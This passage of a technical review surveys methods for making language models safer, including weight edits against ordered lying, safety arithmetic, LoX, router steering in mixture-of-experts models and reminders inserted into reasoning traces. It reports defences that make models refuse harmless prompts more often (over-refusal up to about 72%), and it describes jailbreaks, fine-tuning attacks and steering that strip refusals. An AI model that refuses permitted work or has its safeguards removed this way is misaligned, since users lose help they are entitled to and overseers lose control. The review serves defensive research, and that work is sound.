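For lying, $r = 0.37$, so a channel has a positive contrast only if it is more than about 2.7 times as active when the model is told to lie. If $n^T = 2$ and $n^F = 6$, the contrast is $(2.22 - 2)/1.37 = 0.16$, and a weight of $-0.5$ in that channel scores $0.08$. If $n^F$ were 4, the contrast would be $-0.38$. Setting $\alpha = -1$ deletes a selected weight. The strongest setting, $\alpha = -1.25$, turns a weight of $-0.5$ into $0.125$.

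The 4% figure overstates the size of the edit, because only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights had positive contrasts and the rest of the quota went to weights close to zero. Editing only those with positive contrasts worked equally well.

The table shows averages over five small models. LIARS' BENCH and AI Liar are collections of instructions to lie, and an answer counts as honest if it matches what the model says when asked plainly. "Prompt" means a system prompt that tells the model to be honest or fair.

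| Measure | Unedited | Steering | Prompt | Weight edit | Edit and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers, LIARS' BENCH (higher is better) | 63.0% | 78.7% | 77.4% | 84.9% | not given |
| Honest answers, AI Liar (higher is better) | 54.5% | 74.8% | 53.8% | 79.4% | not given |
| Sexist answers (lower is better) | 57.9% | 50.9% | 30.2% | 24.3% | 11.9% |

The edit clearly changes behaviour, but its lead over the alternatives is less certain. On the lying benchmarks, the lead was statistically significant for three of the five models. The published table lists one of the five as OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, but the averages fit the 1-billion version better. On that model, the honesty prompt did at least as well as the edit on LIARS' BENCH, though the edit was well ahead on AI Liar. On OLMo-2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the prompt beat the edit by 9 to 17 points on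 LIARS' BENCH.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also chose the best of five sets of prompts for each model. When they used one set for all the models, their method's lead over the best alternative shrank to 1.8 points on LIARS' BENCH and disappeared on AI Liar. For developers who can rely on the system prompt, using it is easier and sometimes works as well, although on average it didn't help on AI Liar. Combining the system prompt with their method gave the best result on sexism.

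#### Orders in new formats

Steering vectors often work less well on prompts unlike those used to build them. To see whether the weight edit has the same weakness, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues wrote 1,302 facts in seven formats. Some put the order to lie in the system prompt, the user's message or a retrieved document. Others asked for a multiple-choice answer, a single word or a paragraph, and in the last, the conversation already contained a false answer. They built each intervention from 200 pairs in one format and tested it on all seven.

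In single-turn formats other than the one used to build it, the edit produced honest answers 95.8% of the time on average over four models, compared with 83.4% for steering and 65.3% for the unedited models. Telling the unedited models to be truthful, with no order to lie, gave 97.1%, so the edit left little room for improvement. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering's average varied by 29.5 points depending on which format supplied the vector, while the edit's varied by 2.6 points.

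The edit worked less reliably in conversations that already contained a false answer. It raised honesty from 21% to 90% on Llama and from 61% to 87% on Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it slightly on Phi-4-mini and from 58% to 51% on Falcon3-3B. One possible reason is that the edited weights matter mainly while the model reads the order, and that stage may be over by the time the model is defending an earlier lie. This would fit the result on three models, where editing only about the first half of the layers gave 95% of the full benefit.

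The steering in this comparison acted at one layer, while the edit covered the whole network, so the comparison does not show that weights are a better place to intervene than activations. In a separate test on LIARS' BENCH, steering at several layers beat single-layer steering by 2.4 points but was still 4.2 points short of the edit.

#### What the edit takes away

The edit makes models disobey orders to state falsehoods, which isn't the same as making them honest. Llama's behaviour hardly changed in a test where being honest had a disadvantage but nobody ordered a lie. The edited models also became worse at legitimate fiction. On 150 requests for stories, role-play and counterfactuals containing a false claim, Llama's compliance fell from 97% to 68%. It rarely refused, but it corrected the claim or had the character admit the truth. This is unsurprising, because Llama's edit came from prompts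 that asked for wrong answers in a fictional setting. Steering reduced compliance slightly more, to 63%.

The lying edit also reduced general ability. MMLU scores fell by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 on Llama. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell by 6.2 points on average and by 12 on Phi-4-mini. The honesty prompt lowered MMLU scores by 1.3 points and IFEval scores by 0.3. Some of the weights that make a model obey an order to lie probably also help it obey other orders.

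### Arithmetic with whole models

Other methods find the edit by subtracting one model's weights from another's. This works only if the two models share an architecture and an origin, so that each weight has a counterpart.

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, need a harmful model. They fine-tune a copy of an aligned model on harmful questions with harmful answers, and treat the change in its weights as a direction of harm:

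$$\tau = \theta_{\text{harmful}} - \theta_{\text{aligned}}, \qquad \theta' = \theta_{\text{target}} - \lambda\,\tau_{\text{top}}$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model, and $\tau_{\text{top}}$ keeps only the entries of $\tau$ that are largest in magnitude and sets the others to zero. If three weights are $(1.0,\ 2.0,\ -0.5)$ in the aligned model and $(1.4,\ 1.98,\ -0.8)$ in the harmful copy, the change is $(0.4,\ -0.02,\ -0.3)$. Keeping the two largest entries and subtracting half of them from the aligned model gives $(0.8,\ 2.0,\ -0.35)$. The same subtraction can be applied to another model derived from the aligned one, such as a version fine-tuned for mathematics.

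A second stage adds a steering vector at every layer while the model runs, so the complete method still needs runtime software. Hazra and colleagues call it training-free, but making the harmful copy takes fine-tuning. These are their attack success rates on AdvBench:

| Version | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.8% | 61.0% |
| Subtract the whole change | 21.7% | 63.1% |
| Subtract the largest entries | 12.9% | 39.8% |
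| Steering vector only | 14.6% | 44.2% |
| Largest entries and steering | 6.2% | 24.2% |

Subtracting all the changes made both models slightly worse, so the method depends on discarding the small ones. Combining the two stages worked better than either alone on every test set, but Mistral still answered about a quarter of the AdvBench requests. The NicheHazardQA results are less informative because Hazra and colleagues had used that test set's questions to make the harmful copy.

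Low-rank extrapolation, or LoX, needs a different pair of models: the same model before and after safety training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take the change that safety training made and push the most important part of it further:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{before}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W), \qquad \Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

To find the important part of $\Delta W$, they use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices ordered from largest to smallest. $\mathrm{Proj}_k$ keeps the first $k$ of these. For example, if $\Delta W$ had 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $\mathrm{Proj}_1$ would keep only the 3. They set $k$ to the smallest number that restores the aligned model's safety to within one percentage point, which was 6 for their Llama-2-7B. With $\alpha = 1.25$, those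 six matrices end up 2.25 times as large as safety training made them.

LoX has a narrower purpose than the other edits, which is to make safety survive later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can erode refusals even when the new data is harmless. Perin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with and without LoX and then measured attack success:

| Later fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
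| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Examples that give the model an obedient new identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

The model could still learn with LoX, reaching 36.5% accuracy after training on school mathematics, compared with 37.1% without it. But the identity attack still worked over 40% of the time, and an attacker who controls the fine-tuning can keep training the model.

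ROSI has a similar effect if the developer applies it before fine-tuning. In one experiment by Abu Shairah and colleagues, fine-tuning on Dolly lowered Llama 2's safety on harmful requests from 99.8% to 82.7%. Applying ROSI afterwards raised it only to 85.5%, while applying ROSI first kept it at 98.6%. Fine-tuning may weaken the refusal direction itself, which would leave ROSI less to amplify.

LoX requires no new training, but it needs a copy of the model from before safety training. Perin and colleagues did the safety training themselves on one dataset, so they knew what the difference between the two models' weights contained. Developers often release a base model and a chat model, but the difference between those would mix safety with everything else the chat model learned, so extrapolating it could exaggerate other behaviors too.

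### Changing which experts a model uses

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a small router scores them for every token. Only the few with the highest scores run. Suppose a router scores four experts 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3 and uses the top two. Adding 0.5 to the third score makes it 1.7, so the layer now uses the first and third experts. A developer can change what the model computes this way without changing the experts' weights.

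*MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches for such adjustments automatically. It records the router scores in every layer while the model reads two kinds of text: harmful requests that it refuses, and jailbreak conversations that lead to its first harmful reply. It then trains a small recurrent network, which processes the scores token by token, to tell the two apart. Using gradients through this network, it finds adjustments that would make the network predict a safe reply, and keeps only the larger ones. The language model stays frozen but the small network is trained, so the method is training-free only in the looser sense.

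MASCing adjusts a router's scores only while the model processes the prompt, not while it generates the response, so it needs a runtime hook. A constant added at every step could in principle be stored permanently as a bias. Because MASCing uses a hook, the operator can switch it on and off, unlike the weight edits above.

When a harmful request was spread over several messages, the share of conversations with no harmful reply rose from 52.5% to 83.9%, averaged over seven models. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 4.3 percentage points, but those prompts were general reasoning questions, which rarely look harmful, so a harder test might show a larger rise. Against an attacker that knew about the defence and adapted to the model's replies, three of the models resisted on 74.3% of harmful goals, up from 30.7%. The technique can also relax a model's rules, and te Lintelo and colleagues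 used it to make four models write adult content more often.

A more direct way to look for "safety experts" is to count which experts a model uses more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (June 2026), Marbut, Wheeler and Olson found that experts picked this way gave better steering directions than random experts in only one of three models. MASCing doesn't select experts by simple counts, so its results may still hold. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the counts may pick out experts that detect harmful prompts, while other experts produce the refusal. If so, boosting the experts picked by counting could strengthen the model's recognition of harm without making it refuse.

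## Safety interventions in models that reason before answering

Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace is ordinary text between two markers. In an ordinary chat model, safety training mostly affects the first few words of the reply, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before its reply begins, and these can influence the answer. The trace also gives whoever runs the model a new place to intervene, by checking it or inserting text into it.

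### Why training for reasoning can weaken refusals

Developers often teach reasoning with reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems. This reward does not depend on whether the model refuses harmful requests, so refusals can weaken as reasoning improves. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text, with R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it. On Hades, a set of attacks that use images, the attack success rate was 19% for Qwen2.5-VL and 69% for R1-Onevision.

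The reasoning trace also seems to contribute to harmful answers. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested ZeroThink, an existing method that closes the trace immediately so that the model answers without reasoning. It nearly eliminated harmful answers from five DeepSeek reasoning models, but also made them much worse at mathematics and science. Jeung and colleagues suggest that reasoning can lead a model to interpret a harmful request as harmless, for example by accepting that someone who asks how to build a bomb is merely curious.

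### SafePath: one sentence at the start

Jeung and colleagues wanted models to keep their reasoning but consider safety first. Their main method, SafePath, fine-tunes a model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. This trained version produced the results they emphasise, 90% less harmful output and 83% of jailbreaks blocked for the 8-billion-parameter model.

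The zero-shot version needs no training. The software starts every trace with the same sentence, and the model continues from there. The table compares this version with ZeroThink, with the harm score averaged over two sets of harmful requests and reasoning accuracy over three sets of difficult mathematics and science problems.

| DeepSeek model | Harm score: no defence | SafePath | ZeroThink | Reasoning accuracy: no defence | SafePath | ZeroThink |
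|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55% | 39% | 7% | 52% | 49% | 37% |
| 7B | 45% | 18% | 4% | 65% | 65% | 47% |
| 8B | 37% | 15% | 4% | 63% | 62% | 57% |
| 14B | 33% | 13% | 4% | 76% | 76% | 46% |
| 32B | 26% | 12% | 3% | 75% | 74% | 55% |

This single sentence cut the harm score by more than half on every model except the smallest. Average accuracy barely changed, but scores on some individual tests changed more. The 8B model's score on one mathematics test fell from 90% to 81%, while its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 44% to 53%.

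The sentence has to come early in the trace. When Jeung and colleagues put a similar reminder at the end instead, the harm score on one test set was 30 points higher for the 7B model and 18 points higher for the 8B model. By the end, the trace may already contain a plan for the harmful answer.

### SafeRemind: a reminder when the model seems committed

SafeRemind intervenes at a particular moment in the trace. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) first labelled the paragraphs of 87 traces that the 7B DeepSeek model wrote in response to harmful requests. In traces that led to safe answers, 15% of paragraphs questioned whether the request was harmful, compared with 4% in traces that led to unsafe answers.

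They then looked at the model's uncertainty just before each paragraph, measured by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ coming next. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33. If they are equally likely, it is 0.69. Average entropy was 1.30 before the questioning paragraphs and 1.47 before the other paragraphs. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a line of reasoning, which would make it a good moment to interrupt. This is a guess, and low entropy may only mean that the next word is easy to predict, as "Wait" often is in these traces.

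SafeRemind checks the entropy at each line break. The first time the entropy falls below 0.5, it inserts a reminder that begins "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?" The rest of the reminder is a short safety policy that lists kinds of harmful content, from violent crime to fake news, and instructs the model not to respond if the request involves any of them.

On HarmBench, the share of the 7B model's answers that Llama Guard 3 labelled safe rose from 45% to 90.5%. Under the DeepInception attack, it rose from 62% to 97%. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 88% to 86%.

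Kim and colleagues also found that over-refusal rose from 4.4% to 19.2% on XSTest's harmless prompts. They counted refusals by matching phrases such as "illegal" and "unethical", so some of these replies may have been answers with a warning. But the model did avoid answering some harmless questions, such as what kind of drug crack is.

Inserting the reminder at the start of every trace made all the answers to JailbreakBench safe, compared with 90% for SafeRemind. It also raised over-refusal to 31.6% and lowered mathematics accuracy to 80%. Waiting to insert the reminder, as SafeRemind does, is therefore less safe but has fewer side effects. The comparison doesn't show whether entropy is a better trigger than, say, a random line break.

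### PSR and SafeThink: check and rewrite

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) introduces Progressive Self-Reflection (PSR), a method in which the model checks its own text as it writes. PSR pauses every 32 tokens and gives the model a temporary prompt containing the text so far and an unfinished sentence about whether that text is harmless or harmful. If "harmful" is the more probable next word, the software deletes everything since the last check and the model tries again. The developer can limit the number of checks or let them continue to the end. Another version trains a small network to predict how many checks each request needs.

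With unlimited checks, PSR cut the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests from 77% to 6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44% to 3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on MMLU hardly changed. PSR did much worse against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as encrypted programming tasks. The attack's success rate against Llama fell only from 96% to 61%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that PSR can catch only what the model recognises as harmful. They tested it only on ordinary chat models, so their results are only weak evidence of how well it works inside a reasoning trace.

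SafeThink (Ghosal et al.) uses a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to score each step of the reasoning trace. If the score is below a threshold, the software rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model write the step again. SafeThink is a weaker test of what the reasoning model knows than the other methods are, because the guard model decides when something is wrong, but the reasoning model still has to produce a safe continuation when prompted.

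A reasoning model under attack can apparently reason safely, but it rarely does so unprompted. Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 versions of the model's next reasoning step during attacks, and even the safest stayed below the safety threshold. When they inserted a phrase that mentioned safety, two samples were enough to reach it. Phrases such as "Wait, think again" didn't work, so the mention of safety matters, not just the interruption.

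SafeThink lowered R1-Onevision's attack success rate on Hades from 69% to 6%, and LlamaV-o1's on a mostly text-based set from 63% to 6%. An attack counted as successful if any of three responses was harmful, in either the trace or the answer. Correcting only the first one to three steps was usually enough. Averaged over five models, accuracy on mathematics problems with images stayed at 63.5%. In the same comparison, SafePath's zero-shot sentence lowered the average attack success rate only from 44% to 32%.

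Ghosal and colleagues chose SafeThink's phrase using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks on which they tested the method, which makes its results a little less impressive. Its good scores on mathematics problems also don't rule out that it makes models refuse harmless but alarming requests more often, because such problems seldom look harmful.

### How early the outcome is settled

All these methods assume that a model can use its reasoning trace to reconsider whether to answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (June 2026) tested this assumption on four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts, most of them written to look harmful. Four guard models classified each final answer as a refusal or not.

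They first fitted a linear probe to the activation at the first token of the trace, to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. This is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first word alone predicted almost nothing. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, before the model had written anything. This fits what Zhao, Huang and colleagues found, that the decision to refuse shows up at the last tokens of the template.

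A good prediction at the first token doesn't prove that the trace is useless. If careful reasoning reliably led to refusals of one kind of prompt and answers to another, a probe that recognised the kind of prompt would also predict the outcome. Ri and colleagues therefore cut traces off after 20% of their length and had the model answer eight times from each shortened trace. If $q$ is the share of refusals among those answers, their measure of disagreement is

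$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 for every model, and 0.2 is about the value when 19 of 20 answers agree. So the first fifth of a trace nearly determines the answer the model would give at that point, though the model could still give a different answer after the full trace.

The most direct test compared answers with and without reasoning. Reasoning changed the majority outcome for between 3% and 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set, but it didn't make the models better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. It mostly made Qwen, Olmo and Phi answer more prompts of both kinds, and made GPT-OSS refuse more of both. Forcing the models to reason for longer than usual had little further effect.

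### Meaningful and performative changes of stance

Some traces look like real deliberation. A model may write that a request could be dangerous, then that the user probably has a good reason. To test whether these changes of stance affect the final answer, Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Wherever the stance changed, they made one version of the trace that ended before the change and another that ended after it, then generated 100 final answers from each.

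Suppose that 60% of the answers are refusals before the model writes that the user is probably a teacher, and 20% are afterwards. The change in the text is "meaningful" because it significantly shifted the outcome. If refusals only go from 97% to 96%, the change is "performative" because it barely affected the outcome.

Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a change of stance, and 71% to 92% of those changes were performative. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The few meaningful changes almost always moved the outcome in the direction of the text.

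The word "performative" suggests a show of deliberation, which the test doesn't establish. With 100 answers on each side, a shift from 50% to 60% wouldn't usually be statistically significant, so some changes labelled performative probably had small effects. Others had little room to have an effect, because a turn towards refusal in the trace can hardly raise the refusal rate if the model already refuses 98% of the time.

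PSR, SafeRemind and SafePath generally reduced changes of stance. In Olmo, both total and meaningful changes fell by more than 60% under each method. Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress what little deliberation there is. The refusals of harmless prompts are a better reason to worry than this drop, which could also occur if the model recognised plainly harmful requests at once and rightly never changed its stance.

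### Steering a model that reasons

Even if the outcome is mostly settled before the trace begins, steering the activations is often not enough to control refusals, as Yang, Meier and colleagues found in *Beyond a Single Direction* (May 2026). They took 100 harmful requests that the 8B DeepSeek model had refused, and used the difference-of-means method to steer the model away from refusing.

The effect of steering depended heavily on the reasoning trace. Steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals when the original trace was kept and the model rewrote only its answer. It reversed most of them when the trace was removed, and nearly all when the model wrote a new trace under steering. When steering was then turned off but the new trace was kept, about half of the refusals were still reversed. So the trace can carry a decision into the answer by itself, and can partly counteract a change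 to the activations.

This seems to conflict with Ri and colleagues' results, but the experiments test different things. A trace that a model writes normally tends to agree with the model's initial leaning, so it rarely changes the outcome. When Yang and colleagues combined a trace that pointed toward one outcome with activations that pointed toward the other, the trace had a clear effect. SafePath also shows that a sentence the model wouldn't have written can change what follows, so an outcome that is predictable at the first token can still change later.

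The result suggests that defensive steering should act while the model writes its reasoning trace, not just its answer. Yang and colleagues tested only one model and only steered it away from refusal, so it's uncertain whether steering towards refusal works the same way.

### The cost in refusals of harmless prompts

Ri and colleagues tested three of the methods on their full set of prompts. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate.

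| Model | No defence | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 6.0% | 86.9%, 6.1% | 80.8%, 11.0% | 68.2%, 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 70.6%, 21.2% | 38.0%, 43.5% | 32.5%, 44.9% | 30.7%, 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 38.5% | 32.7%, 70.6% | 33.3%, 70.4% | 31.9%, 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5%, 44.9% | 29.8%, 42.7% | 21.3%, 49.2% | 22.5%, 48.8% |

SafePath cut Olmo's attack success rate by 40 points but raised its over-refusal rate by 28. On Qwen, it cut attack success by 19 points and raised over-refusal by 7.5. No method in the study, including its six trained defences, lowered both rates on any model.

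Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly make models refuse more, without making them better at choosing what to refuse. The table supports this for some models more than others. Without a defence, Olmo refused 29% of harmful prompts and 21% of harmless ones, a gap of 8 points. With SafePath, it refused 69% of harmful prompts and 49% of harmless ones, a gap of 20 points. Qwen's gap grew from 7 points to 18. Some widening is likely whenever a model that answers almost everything starts to refuse more, but these two models may also have become somewhat more selective. GPT-OSS's gap stayed at about 29 points. Phi's went from 14 points to −4, so it ended up refusing harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

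These results differ from the original ones partly because of how Ri and colleagues reimplemented the methods. Their SafePath is essentially the original, so its figures are the fairest test of an original method. Their SafeRemind inserts a short question instead of the long policy, up to three times, and looks for a sudden drop in entropy instead of using a fixed threshold. Their PSR checks only the trace and allows at most four rounds of reflection. If each check counts as a round, it covers only the first 128 tokens, which might be why it had no effect on Qwen.

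The prompts were also much harder. Ri and colleagues left out the common sets of plain harmful requests because the models already did well on them. On AdvBench, for example, the four models answered only 3% to 12% of requests without any defence. The harmless prompts were hard too. Olmo refused 24% of them in OR-Bench but 4% in XSTest, so a user with ordinary questions would see far fewer refusals than the table suggests. Difficult prompts don't fully explain the rise in over-refusal, though, because Kim and colleagues found a similar rise on XSTest with their own version of SafeRemind.

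Finally, Kim and colleagues mainly counted answers that a guard model labelled safe, while Ri and colleagues counted refusals. A reply can be safe without being a refusal. On XSTest's harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3 labelled 75% of the 7B DeepSeek model's answers safe when no defence was applied, but only 33.5% contained a refusal phrase. Ri and colleagues' attack success rates may therefore count some harmless replies as successful attacks.

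The original studies show that a short insertion can make a reasoning model's answers much safer, particularly when the model had little safety training, as with the DeepSeek models. The studies hardly tested harmless prompts that look harmful, so they don't show that the model has become better at recognising harm. A developer might reasonably add SafePath's sentence to a model like Qwen3-8B, which answers most jailbreaks and rarely refuses. Adding it to Phi-4-Reasoning would be a mistake, because with the sentence added, the model refused 72% of the harmless prompts and still answered about a third of the harmful ones.

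## Side effects on harmless requests, general ability and robustness

Researchers usually choose the tests for the safety methods they propose, and many check for side effects mainly with exam questions, which rarely look harmful. Independent tests of activation steering have found worse side effects. Steered models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and some lose general ability. Steering for an unrelated purpose can also make a model easier to jailbreak.

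### Repairing a known failure

PatchBench, published in October 2026, measures how a repair affects a model's answers to requests close to the one it was meant to fix. Canesse and colleagues started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections. They removed duplicates, malformed prompts and prompts without a clear harmful aim, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open-weight models. The WildGuard classifier picked out 6,380 replies that were unsafe and answered the request. A language model then compared these replies in pairs to rank them by harmfulness, and the researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50. This left 400 failures, each a prompt and one model's harmful answer to it.

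Another language model, Mistral Large, wrote the 29 related prompts, or neighbours, for each failure. Ten are harmless, of which five share the original prompt's structure and five share its alarming words. For example, one original prompt is a request for ways to make a pistol fire silently using everyday materials. A harmless neighbour with the same structure might be about making a bicycle run silently using everyday materials, and one with the same alarming words might be about the law on silencers for pistols.

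Canesse and colleagues tested four of the steering methods described earlier. Fixed steering pushes every prompt towards refusal, CAST switches that push on or off, and AdaSteer and AlphaSteer vary its strength. Each cell below gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless neighbours not refused. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B |
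|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2%, 97.1% | 40.1%, 98.6% | 18.2%, 98.8% | 32.2%, 99.2% |
| Fixed steering | 88.4%, 47.8% | 95.6%, 66.8% | 87.1%, 28.4% | 89.9%, 63.2% |
| CAST | 81.5%, 70.8% | 82.5%, 82.4% | 58.5%, 76.8% | 67.5%, 91.4% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5%, 65.3% | 87.9%, 84.4% | 87.6%, 86.7% | 77.2%, 96.0% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7%, 73.8% | 92.5%, 94.2% | 65.8%, 94.8% | 73.2%, 95.8% |

The models had answered all of the original prompts, but even without any defence they refused 18% to 40% of the reworded harmful prompts in this test. Rewording a successful attack therefore often makes it fail.

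On Qwen, AlphaSteer refused nearly as many harmful prompts as fixed steering and lost only 4 points on harmless ones. On Llama, every method refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. But in a test by AlphaSteer's designers, the same Llama model with AlphaSteer refused only 9% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

The changes in MMLU score, in percentage points, look quite different:

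| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering | −6.2 | −20.8 | −17.2 | −21.6 |
| CAST | −0.07 | −3.4 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| AdaSteer | −5.8 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −11.9 |
| AlphaSteer | −2.5 | −4.9 | −10.2 | −10.3 |

With CAST, Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.28% to 68.21%, a net loss of about 10 questions in 14,000. But its refusal rate on harmless neighbours rose from 2.9% to 29.2%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed this side effect. CAST presumably switched on for very few of the exam questions. If the scoring only compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, as is common, a refusal could not have shown up in the score.

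AlphaSteer had the opposite problem on Mistral and Gemma. It preserved about 95% of the harmless neighbours but lowered each model's MMLU score by 10 points. Its push should vanish on prompts like the harmless ones used to fit it, which here were everyday instructions and prompts from the CoCoNot collection. MMLU's exam questions, each preceded by five worked examples, may have been too unlike both.

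### Shared words and shared structure

Some of the harmless prompts share alarming words with the original prompt and others share its structure, so comparing refusals of the two kinds shows which resemblance triggers mistaken refusals. Fixed steering made several models refuse many prompts of both kinds. AdaSteer made Llama refuse many of the prompts with shared alarming words. CAST made Llama refuse more of the prompts with shared structure, and Gemma more of those with shared words.

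AlphaSteer's losses on Llama came mostly from shared structure. Its average loss over the two groups was 23 points, so if the loss from shared words was small, the loss from shared structure was probably around 40 points. Refusals caused by shared structure would baffle a user, because nothing in the prompt sounds dangerous.

The data used to fit the methods may be one cause. Canesse and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts from PatchBench, some of which include a block of multiple-choice answers, with harmless prompts from other sources. A linear score fitted to that contrast could reflect the format of the harmful prompts as well as their content. If so, adding harmless prompts in the same formats might reduce the problem with little effort.

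These harmless prompts are much harder than ordinary requests, since each one resembles a request the model got wrong. The measurements seem sound. When GPT-4o wrote these prompts instead, the methods' average ranking stayed the same. WildGuard agreed with human labels on 92.6% of 202 replies. It missed 11 refusals and wrongly flagged 4 other replies as refusals, so the true side effects may be slightly larger.

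The ranking of the methods is less stable across models. On Llama-4-Scout, a mixture of experts with 109 billion parameters, fixed steering left 94.5% of harmless neighbours unrefused, while AlphaSteer left only 74.8%. But fixed steering also refused fewer harmful prompts, 62.5% compared with AlphaSteer's 79.7%. Fixed steering was probably tuned to a weaker strength on this model, so the comparison reflects the chosen strengths as much as the methods.

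### Why stronger steering costs more

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, give a mathematical reason why a little steering can be cheap and a lot of it expensive. They define alignment, $B$, as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of the correct answer to a question. They make three assumptions about steering with strength $r$:

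1. Steering moves the final activation by a distance $\lambda r$, proportional to the strength.
2. If the request concerns the steered behaviour, each unit of that distance raises the logit of every aligned answer, relative to every misaligned one, by at least a margin $\Delta$.
3. If the question has nothing to do with the behaviour, the movement raises and lowers the logits of the likeliest answers at random.

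By the first two assumptions, the gap between aligned and misaligned logits grows by at least $\Delta\lambda r$. This gives

$$B(r) \ge \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\lambda r + \operatorname{arctanh} B(0)\big)$$

The published theorem omits the ½ that appears in its proof. The function tanh is S-shaped and nearly straight in the middle. Suppose $\Delta\lambda = 1$ and a model refuses 25% of harmful requests, so $B(0) = -0.5$. The formula then guarantees that the model refuses at least 48% at strength 1, 71% at strength 2 and 87% at strength 3.

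The damage comes from the third assumption. Suppose the correct answer to a question has a probability of 50% and two wrong answers have 25% each. If steering raises one wrong answer's logit by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.2, the two changes don't cancel, because softmax uses exponentials and the raised answer gains more than the lowered one loses. The correct answer's probability falls to 49.5%, or to 48.1% if the shifts are 0.4. Doubling the strength roughly quadruples the loss, from 0.5 percentage points to 1.9. At first, safety rises in proportion to the steering strength, while the damage grows with its square.

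Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B and its chat version. Performance on exam questions and programming peaked near zero steering strength and fell roughly as predicted. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn alignment from negative to positive, with what they describe as a tolerable loss of helpfulness. These experiments are stronger evidence that steering reduces helpfulness than the theorem about helpfulness, which sets only a loose upper limit. For a question the model answers correctly half the time, the limit can be 80% even without steering, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out an improvement.

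The theory also suggests why an exam can miss needless refusals. It treats exam questions as unrelated to refusal, but a question about killing a Python process has an activation that already resembles those of harmful requests. Steering would push such a question consistently towards refusal, as in the second assumption, so the harm would grow in proportion to the steering strength, even at low strengths. Wolf and colleagues identify a range of strengths in which steering does little harm, but that range probably doesn't exist for these prompts.

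### Losing ability by amplifying one feature

If steering damages abilities by adding noise, steering towards something unrelated to safety should damage them too. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) includes a relevant experiment. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The one in this experiment had 24,576 features for layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, with 32 active at a time.

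To find a refusal feature, they had the model refuse to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They set these candidate features to a high value and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests. To steer the model, they held this feature at 10 or 12 for every prompt. The last column shows results with a system prompt that asks the model to consider safety.

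| Measure | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
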